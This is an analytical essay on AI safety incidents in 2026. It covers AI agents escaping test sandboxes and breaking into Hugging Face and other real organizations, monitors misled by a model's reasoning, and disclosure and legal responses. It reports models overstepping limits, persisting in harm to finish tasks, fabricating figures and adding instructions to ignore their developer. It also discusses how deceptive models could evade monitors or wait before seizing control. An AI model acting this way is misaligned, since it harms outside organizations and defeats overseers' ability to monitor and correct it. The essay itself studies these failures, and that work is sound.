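Feedback became much faster. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, but the September alert shows the monitoring can work on a real case. But the monitoring can't alert staff to behavior it doesn't recognize, and stopping an agent still took much longer than noticing it.

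The causes became somewhat clearer when OpenAI searched millions of its models' past attempts at tasks and found that training had rewarded similar behavior. That is a better explanation than a faulty software library. But in October OpenAI had further incidents that it could not convincingly explain.

There is little evidence about psychological safety. Staff noticed the earlier warning signs, and nothing in OpenAI's report suggests they were afraid to mention them. The company has promised clearer rules on how to pass on concerns and who can stop an experiment. These should help if staff have no clear way to report a warning, but a junior employee may still hesitate to halt an expensive training run over an uncertain alert.

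OpenAI tried to limit the damage a test could do by restricting what an agent can reach. But as models get better at hacking, the same gap in a sandbox can lead to more damage. The Hugging Face attack could also have gone further if so many of its coordinators hadn't stopped running on July 12. One of the outside investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

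OpenAI learned only part of the lesson. It became better at catching agents that leave their sandboxes, but it hadn't yet trained them to stay inside. After July, it searched for related failures instead of repairing only the service that the agents had used, which is how it found the Medicare case. It also tested Astra on a situation modeled on the attack, and Astra left the forbidden target alone. But in September, another agent got past network restrictions by a different route.

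## What other AI developers did after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026 that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Other developers could learn from this while losing almost nothing themselves. Anthropic ran similar hacking tests, and on July 23 it began searching its records for signs that a model had reached the internet. It found some the same day.

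### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its search of 141,006 test runs. By July 24, Anthropic had discovered that its models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. When it published its findings on July 30, it had made contact with two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

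In each case, the model's task was to break into an imaginary company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the imaginary company's name and got into a database. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

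The search missed a fourth incident because the AI agents Anthropic used to find the relevant records overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered these runs in August while gathering records for METR. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* explains that in January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. The model then broke into an outside organization's machine and continued until it had used up its allotted computing.

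Anthropic next searched about 481 million records from a much wider range of tests and training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The feedback delay for the January incident was about seven months, and it might have been much longer if OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic might also have found the incident later if it hadn't been preparing to show its records to outsiders.

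### One testing company and several developers

According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, Meta disclosed on August 6 that one of its models had broken into a real company during a safety test. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* links breaches at three developers to a single testing company, and attributes part of the problem to the supply of tests rather than to each developer's models.

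A developer that looked only at its own records could easily have missed this, because an incident at one company looks like an isolated mistake. Several incidents involving the same supplier suggest that its other customers should check their tests too. If Anthropic had noticed the January incident at the time and told other developers, some of them might have checked Irregular's tests before the summer.

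### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had apparently mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. The company was also cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognized that its target was real.

In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and changed the evidence it was shown. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was willing to do harm to finish a task.

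The researchers also restarted the model that had stopped by itself, and it kept attacking in most of the new runs. Anthropic had been optimistic partly because of a lucky outcome, which Dahlin and colleagues would call a spurious success.

AI developers can come much closer than most organizations to rerunning a failure with one thing changed, which lets them learn more from a single case. But the reruns are simulations, and a model may behave differently if it detects that. The reruns also haven't fully explained the incidents. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

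Anthropic says it made overly strong claims in July partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In the Medicare case, OpenAI instead delayed telling Australia until it had a fuller account. Other organizations can protect themselves once they know the facts, so it seems better to publish the facts early and label the explanation as provisional.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes made in the month after the first disclosure. The company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. It then introduced a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

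Anthropic also asked outside testers to check that each test is sealed off from the internet and that its task can be solved. It asked them to tell the model what is off limits, and to phrase this as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a fact that might turn out to be false. Checking that tasks are solvable addresses a problem both companies had. OpenAI's agents had gone looking for help with impossible tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 broke out after making its own task impossible.

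Anthropic then tested part of OpenAI's explanation for the break-in, that training had rewarded cheating. It trained a model on 80 exercises in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organizations. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is stronger evidence about causes than a search of old records because the researchers introduced the suspected cause themselves. It shows that rewarded cheating can lead to such attacks, but not that it caused the ones in July.

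Anthropic had taken some precautions before the incidents. That spring it moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and froze its training exercises for about a month to repair them. More than 10% of the exercises had problems. But this work largely overlooked tests, especially those run by outside companies. Reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings about faulty exercises as false alarms.

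Newer models behaved better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate the danger.

### OpenAI's rules for reporting misalignment

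In early September, outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki where OpenAI's agents had been writing, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the agents' activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* mentions a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks. Independent investigators then found ten more websites where the agents had left messages, including a high school teacher's chemistry site.

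OpenAI published its rules for reporting misalignment on September 16. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment teams then place on one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones involving other organizations, will take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders.

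OpenAI says it will favor publication even when it isn't sure that an incident matters. The six cases it published with the rules include some that caused no known harm. In one, an unreleased model wrote summaries for itself and added instructions to ignore its developer's messages. In another, a model that couldn't find a company's earnings made them up. Other developers can learn from these small losses by checking their own models for the same behavior.

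The deadlines are weakest for the cases that matter most to outsiders. The Medicare break-in was complex and involved another organization, so it would probably have been put on the slowest track. OpenAI can send an early notice before it finishes investigating, but it can also delay details for security or legal reasons. It also decides for itself which cases qualify.

### What the law requires

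California's advanced AI law, SB 53, has required developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for those reports.

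| Channel | What it collects | Deadline | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rules (voluntary) | Misalignment, even if its importance is uncertain | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | The public |
| California (in force) | Mainly incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State officials |
| New York (from 2027) | Similar incidents | 72 hours | State officials |
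| European Union (in force) | Serious incidents, including major security breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code | EU and national authorities |

The laws are compulsory but narrow. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like OpenAI's. The agents' posts on the wiki don't clearly fit the European categories either. California also keeps individual reports confidential, so other developers can't learn the details from them. NASA's aviation reporting system, by contrast, removes names and lets anyone search the reports.

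These duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. The Next Web points out that finding out can be expensive, as Anthropic's long search shows. A law that requires companies to report what they find, but not to look, gives them a reason to look less carefully. OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. That requirement would cover more of the recent incidents, but still only those that a developer detects.

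### What outside assessors may publish

Outside evaluators can look for incidents that a developer has missed or would prefer not to mention. In September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will examine how good the company's alignment tests are, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo will check whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether the company would notice.

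thezvi quotes the terms that Apollo announced. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

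These terms would at least let readers know that something was missing. But the most useful information after a failure is often an employee's account of why a decision seemed reasonable, and outsiders may have no independent way to find that out. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had no such account of why staff let the test continue on June 27.

thezvi argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors will work for limited periods, can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and won't check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although one of those led the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic gave METR broader terms for investigating its four incidents. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information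 with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and METR's findings will be a better test of the terms than the announcement was.

### Whether staff can speak

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the end of September. In an essay quoted by thezvi, he argues that AI companies should run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection to survive human error. As far as he knew, he never met a colleague with experience in aviation or nuclear safety in his three and a half years at OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct".

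Robinson's essay started an argument about learning from failure. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, said he regretted helping to spread the idea of "iterative deployment", releasing models gradually and learning from what goes wrong. He still thinks developers should learn from experience what they can't learn otherwise, but he objects to releasing models with known flaws. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon replied that if developers have now learned it is too dangerous to go much further, they learned that through iterative deployment. Both could be right, because Brundage is objecting to what Edmondson would call preventable failures, and people can still learn from those even though they cause avoidable harm.

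At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. On October 1, it said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). A week later, the three published an open letter warning that the dismissals had discouraged their former colleagues from speaking freely. OpenAI replied that it had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns and had never dismissed anyone for doing so, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

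Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but had given him no details. He said that "talking to METR was my job" and that he thought he was really fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni denied leaking the company's intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons.

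An outsider can't tell who is right. A company has to protect some secrets and may have good reasons not to discuss former employees in public. But psychological safety depends on what the remaining staff believe. If they don't know what the three did wrong, they can't tell which conversations with outsiders are safe, and the cautious choice is to have fewer. Nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff now report fewer problems.

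OpenAI also lost people who understood the failure well. KC and colleagues speculated that an organization may still learn after dismissing those responsible for a failure, because the people who observed it stay, but OpenAI dismissed people who had helped to investigate the failure.

Formal protections may not settle such cases. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns invites staff to report safety problems but also lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. METR doesn't clearly belong to any of those groups, even if it is better able than a government lawyer to understand the problem.

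### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, the day the company announced its assessors. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, created a public nuisance and broke unfair competition law. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it has disclosed publicly. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. No court has tested the allegations.

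OpenAI responded that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. It cited its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, and its notices to affected organizations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

The case for penalties is that OpenAI's tests put other people at risk without their consent. Hugging Face bore part of the harm, and a developer that doesn't pay for such harm has too little reason to prevent it. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The three warning signs that OpenAI's staff noticed in the preceding weeks give that argument some support. If the figure of 80 is right, voluntary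 disclosure also left out a lot.

The argument for protected reporting is that companies will record and publish less if what they write can be used as evidence against them. NPR reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI drew partly on the company's own disclosures. Anthropic searched for incidents that two of the victims hadn't noticed, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that by September California Attorney General Rob Bonta was examining Anthropic too. Another developer might conclude that it is safer not to search for incidents.

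Both arguments depend on what a penalty is for. Suppose a developer finds an incident that nobody else has noticed. Disclosing it would cost $50 million in investigations and lost business. Hiding it would cost $200 million if it came out, which has a 20% chance of happening, so the expected cost is $40 million. The government could change these invented numbers in several ways:

| Policy | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of hiding |
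|---|---|---|
| No change | $50 million | $40 million |
| $20 million fine for any incident that becomes known | $70 million | $44 million |
| $100 million fine for hiding an incident | $50 million | $60 million |
| Legal protection that saves a company $20 million if it discloses | $30 million | $40 million |

A fine for the incident itself makes hiding it more attractive, because a company that discloses is certain to pay. The other two policies make disclosure cheaper than hiding. But the example leaves out that a fine for incidents also encourages companies to prevent them. And protection for every disclosed incident would let a careless company escape responsibility by disclosing.

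As a compromise, aviation protects reports of unintentional violations but not of accidents or crimes. A similar system for AI could protect prompt reports of near misses and punish late reports, concealment and reckless tests. A developer could then still face penalties for the Hugging Face attack, because it harmed another company, but could safely report a model that left its sandbox and did no damage.

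### Tens of thousands of incidents

In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. According to Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), the incidents included successful and failed attempts to get around safeguards, and most had caused no known harm. In some tests, developers were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave.

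The total doesn't show how dangerous the models are. Developers run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a low rate of misbehavior produces thousands of cases. Asianet Newsable gives the example of Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test it couldn't complete any other way. In 200,000 such runs, that would be 3,000 incidents. According to *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026), Anthropic rated all the cases it found as low severity. The model had crossed a weak barrier, changed nothing, stopped and reported what it had done.

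AI developers have far more cases to study than rocket makers had. Varied cases can help researchers find a common cause, as they seem to have helped specialist airlines. But Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) points out that most of the AI cases are not public. Each developer can therefore learn mainly from its own.

Someone also has to decide which cases deserve attention. Anthropic's first scan picked out 9.2 million records, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take one person nearly 400 years of full-time work. Developers therefore have to rely on AI to sort the records, but that AI can be misled. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the internet was simulated.

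OpenAI told ITPro that it prioritizes cases by their effect on other organizations and their severity. That is reasonable when victims may need a warning, but it could hide early signs of a new problem. The agents' message board had harmed no outside organization in May 2026, so it would have ranked low. By July, other agents were using such boards to coordinate an attack. Airlines similarly paid less attention to kinds of near miss that had not yet caused an accident.

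A developer could also have people examine a random sample of the cases it ranks low. If 1% of those cases shared an overlooked problem, a sample of 300 would include three of them on average and miss the problem about 5% of the time. But sampling would not have helped Anthropic find four incidents among 481 million records.

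## Whether a gradual takeoff leaves time to learn

By late 2026, AI developers had thousands of small failures to study. People disagree about whether these will help developers control far more capable systems. This is a new version of an older dispute about whether people can make a dangerous technology safe through trial and error.

### Trial and error when a mistake may be final

In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error against what he called trial without error, the rule that nobody may try something new until they can show it will do no harm. He argued that this rule prevents some harm but makes people less safe overall, because they discover many dangers, and many remedies, only by using things. He thought people should guard against a danger in advance if they could predict it and knew what to do about it. Otherwise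 they should rely mostly on resilience, the ability to recover from harm and learn from it.

The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 1980 that trial and error was unsuitable for nuclear power. He said that trial and error works only if there is good reason to expect errors to be small, and if people can recognize and correct them immediately. A nuclear accident can be enormous, and a leak may cause illnesses that nobody notices for years. Nuclear power therefore lacked modest stakes and fast feedback, two of the five conditions for learning.

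Wildavsky answered such objections by arguing that refusing a technology is dangerous too. His answer is good for harms a society can survive, but weak for irreversible errors. Suppose each trial of a technology carries a 1% chance of irreversible disaster. If people never learn how to reduce that chance, the probability of at least one disaster in 100 trials is about 63%. They have to learn enough from survivable failures to prevent the irreversible one.

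### What AI researchers expect to learn beforehand

In a gradual takeoff, AI rises far beyond human ability over years, passing through intermediate systems. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, made the best-known case for expecting one in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. His main reason was that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one that already has large effects. Even a four-year doubling would be fast, since an economy growing at 3% a year takes more than 20 years to double.

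OpenAI made learning from intermediate systems part of its strategy. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), the company reasoned that putting AI into many people's hands would quickly expose its flaws. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended a similar view that month. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* quotes them as writing that there was no proven playbook and that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". The flattering GPT-4o update shows the appeal and limits of this policy, because users exposed the flattery within days but not the harm to vulnerable people.

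Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are much more pessimistic. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides AI development into the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. They argue that developers can make many mistakes in the first period, but that their methods must work on the first system in the second, because nobody would be left to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach if something goes wrong in space.

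In a 2022 reply to an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, Christiano accepted that there would be a first critical attempt but denied that developers could learn little about alignment before it. So his disagreement with them is mainly about how closely the critical attempt will resemble the earlier ones.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave several reasons for doubting that resemblance in his 2022 essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. A model that stops misbehaving may have become safe, or it may have become better at hiding its misbehavior, much as the cyclist Lance Armstrong passed drug tests while doping. A model may behave well while people are in control and differently once they aren't. Today's models may be too simple to have the faults that matter, and models far beyond human ability may be unlike anything people have dealt with before.

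Some developers changed their position in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks. Studying their alignment, he thinks, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach developers a great deal, and he now wants more time to learn from them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September that the best approach was to combine continued development with a coordinated slowdown where necessary, according to Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. Both companies still want to learn from the models they build, but they now doubt that they will learn fast enough without a slowdown.

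### Whether small failures will come first

If AI improves gradually, a fault that would be catastrophic in a very capable system should first appear in a weaker one. The Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern. OpenAI's agents began by leaving files for one another, and two months later hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, without doing lasting damage. Amodei thinks an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could have caused a catastrophe.

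He also worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If he is right, the small failure came first, but developers may have less than a year to act on the lesson.

The case against relying on small failures is that steady progress overall can hide sudden jumps in a particular ability. Pachocki gives an example in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for over a year when, after an upgrade, one model began answering long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki expects more abilities to emerge as models improve, but he says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. If the ability to attack computer networks had arrived as abruptly, the first break-in might have been much larger.

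More troubling, some failures may have no small version. An AI that wanted to escape human control, and understood that people would stop a weak attempt, would have a reason to behave well until it expected to succeed. Earlier models would plausibly be worse at judging when to wait, so some would try too soon and get caught, but only if models become willing to try before they become good at waiting. The record so far gives good reason to expect small failures of carelessness and overpersistence before large ones, but much less reason to expect a small attempt at taking control before a large one.

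### Whether anyone will see them

Developers can inspect their models much more thoroughly than a hospital can inspect its staff. They can record every action, search millions of records for a pattern, and rerun an incident with one detail changed. OpenAI and Anthropic both found break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed. A model that is only beginning to deceive people will probably do it badly, so developers may catch some early attempts and use them to build better detectors.

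A deceptive system's failures are the least likely to be seen because the system is trying to hide them, so the failures that developers find are a biased sample. Suppose a model fails 100 times through carelessness and 100 times while deliberately hiding what it did. Monitors catch 90% of the careless failures and 10% of the hidden ones. The developer sees 90 careless failures and 10 hidden ones, and concludes that deception accounts for a tenth of the failures when it accounts for half.

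Now suppose the next model has half as many failures of each kind but is better at hiding, so that monitors catch only 2% of the hidden ones. The developer sees 45 careless failures and one hidden failure. Recorded deception has fallen by 90%, although actual deception has fallen by only 50%. A developer who retrains a model whenever it gets caught may cause this, because the training discourages getting caught as well as misbehaving.

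Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse, and models to notice more often that someone is testing or training them. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found its models harder to monitor as they become more capable. Better detectors could reverse this trend, but a developer can't confirm that it has reversed just by counting the failures the detectors catch.

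### Whether the lessons will hold for more capable systems

Christiano's optimism depends on successive models having enough in common. Developers train them in broadly similar ways, so a kind of training that causes trouble in one model may well cause trouble in the next, and the same remedy may work. There is some evidence for this. The remedies that Anthropic's automated researchers found still worked on larger models. Anthropic also found that rewarding cheating can lead a model to attack other organizations, which is a lesson about training rather than about any one model.

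Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that all these lessons come from systems people can still stop, but the critical system would be one they can't. Researchers can't safely give a model a real opportunity to take control, and if they simulate one, a capable model may recognize the simulation. Going from a weak model to a somewhat stronger one therefore gives limited evidence about the step that matters most.

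Developers also often know that a remedy works without knowing why, so they can't tell when it will stop working. Unlike Jackie Stewart's drive shaft, AI models are largely grown through repeated optimization instead of being designed part by part. According to Kumari, Pachocki says researchers may understand a model's individual components and still be unable to explain the behavior of the whole.

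Lessons about organizations probably last longer than lessons about models. An AI company that has learned to give one person clear authority to stop a test can apply that lesson to any model, whereas a filter that contains today's agents may not contain next year's. The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it kept allowing internet access that had been acceptable for weaker models. But even good procedures depend on people noticing that something is wrong.

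### Counting learning cycles

A simple model can show how speed and transfer combine. It is only an illustration, and it starts with this equation:

Learning cycles per doubling = doubling time / cycle length

A learning cycle starts with a failure and includes noticing it, explaining it, fixing it and spreading the lesson. The doubling time is the time AI capability takes to double. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models could complete was doubling roughly every four months, or 122 days.

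OpenAI took about 55 days to recognize that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal. If every cycle took 55 days, developers would complete about 2 per doubling, compared with about 11 if each cycle took 11 days. The figure for 55-day cycles is an overestimate, because it leaves no time to explain and fix the failure.

A company can study many failures at once, so it may learn far more than two things in four months. But it can test a remedy, find it inadequate and try a better one only about twice in that time, because each correction has to wait for the previous one.

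Many of the lessons won't apply after the next doubling. Suppose first that 80% of them do, and then halve that share to 40%, counting one lesson per cycle:

| Cycle length | Cycles per doubling | Lessons still useful after one doubling, if 80% carry over | If 40% carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 days | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 11 days | 11.1 | 8.9 | 4.4 |

Over one doubling, halving the share that carries over does as much damage as doubling the length of the cycle. Over many doublings it does more, because old lessons have to survive each one. If *N* is the number of new lessons per doubling and *T* the share that carries over, the stock of old lessons that still apply approaches:

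NT + NT² + NT³ + … = NT / (1 − T)

With 11-day cycles, that comes to about 44 lessons if 80% carry over at each doubling, but only about 7 if 40% do. How much carries over can matter as much as how quickly developers learn, since a developer with 55-day cycles and 80% transfer would have about 9 lessons, slightly more than one with 11-day cycles and 40% transfer.

A fast cycle also doesn't guarantee that an organization learns. OpenAI resumed its tests with a rebuilt package library 11 days after agents took over the old one, but agents were back on the internet within a day. If nobody notices a failure, the cycle is never completed, however slowly AI advances.

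### Why task length is a rough measure

The four-month figure comes from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It's a reasonable measure of how much work an agent can do by itself. But the tasks are mostly in software, and they have clear instructions and results that are easy to score. Models might improve quickly on these tasks and much more slowly on work where success has no exact definition, or the other way around.

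Task length doesn't directly measure what makes a failure dangerous either. A model that can work twice as long isn't necessarily twice as good at hiding its intentions, and it may be more than twice as dangerous if the extra time is just enough to finish an attack. Pachocki's mathematics example suggests that some abilities appear between one upgrade and the next. A developer could see no new kinds of failure over several doublings in task length, and then see several during the next doubling.

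The doubling time may not stay at four months. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. If the doubling time halved to 61 days, a developer with 55-day cycles would complete about one cycle per doubling.

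AI could also speed up the search for remedies, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki expects such help but doubts it will match the possible acceleration in the early stage of training.

### How much time pacing would add

Amodei wrote in September that an "extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. One extra year would allow about 7 more 55-day cycles or 33 more 11-day cycles. He also proposed giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, which would help find failures sooner and find some that the company had missed.

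In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei rejected a pause but proposed more specific measures. The most relevant here is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing this to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

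The forecaster Eli Lifland estimated what these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median delays from a model of AI progress, and warns that the results for the long waiting period are highly uncertain. Dividing his delays by the two cycle lengths gives:

| Measure | Estimated delay | Extra 55-day cycles | Extra 11-day cycles |
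|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 14-day wait, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days | Less than 0.1 | 0.2–0.3 |

The delays given for the two waiting periods are to the full automation of AI research. The delays to the automation of nearly all white-collar work are longer, about 3.5 to 5 months and 4 weeks respectively. The estimate for the legal waiting period generously assumes that the period starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

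The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude remain once AI begins improving itself. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, enough for one 55-day cycle with 29 days left over.

But besides adding to the total delay, a waiting period ensures that people have some time with a new model before it helps to build its successor. Researchers could use the new model for safety work throughout the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A 14-day wait would have been just long enough for OpenAI to recognize the Hugging Face break-in, but not the Medicare one. A 60-day wait would have been long enough to recognize both, with very little time left to act on the Medicare break-in.

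The six-week training delay may also be worth more than two or three days of learning. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using the time to review its training data and exercises, and is moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and related work. That could shorten its learning cycles. A developer also has to learn any lesson about the data used in initial training before that training starts, or wait until the next model to apply it.

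Shortening the cycle may generally be easier than slowing AI down. Cutting it from 55 days to 11 gives a developer five times as many cycles per doubling. Getting the same increase from a slowdown would mean stretching the doubling time from four months to 20. Faster cycles also don't require rivals to agree. But they don't make the lessons carry over, and if models soon become too dangerous to learn from by trial and error, developers may need the slowdown as well.

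Lifland thinks they do, and would start with a pause. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align AI that far exceeds human ability, and argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement. Amodei had already argued that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such AI first. In terms of the model, they disagree about how many cycles the world has time for and also about how many are needed, which nobody has estimated well.

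In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on November 30, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. If a safeguard needed ten learning cycles, developers would have to wait for all ten, whether they took four months or two years, so the proposal doesn't depend on guessing how long learning will take. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

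For now, neither proposal would add a definite number of days. Amodei's essay gives no values for the thresholds, according to Diario TI. OpenAI wants to base its thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki has set no first limit or date. It also cites Microsoft's AI chief as saying that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Infocom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

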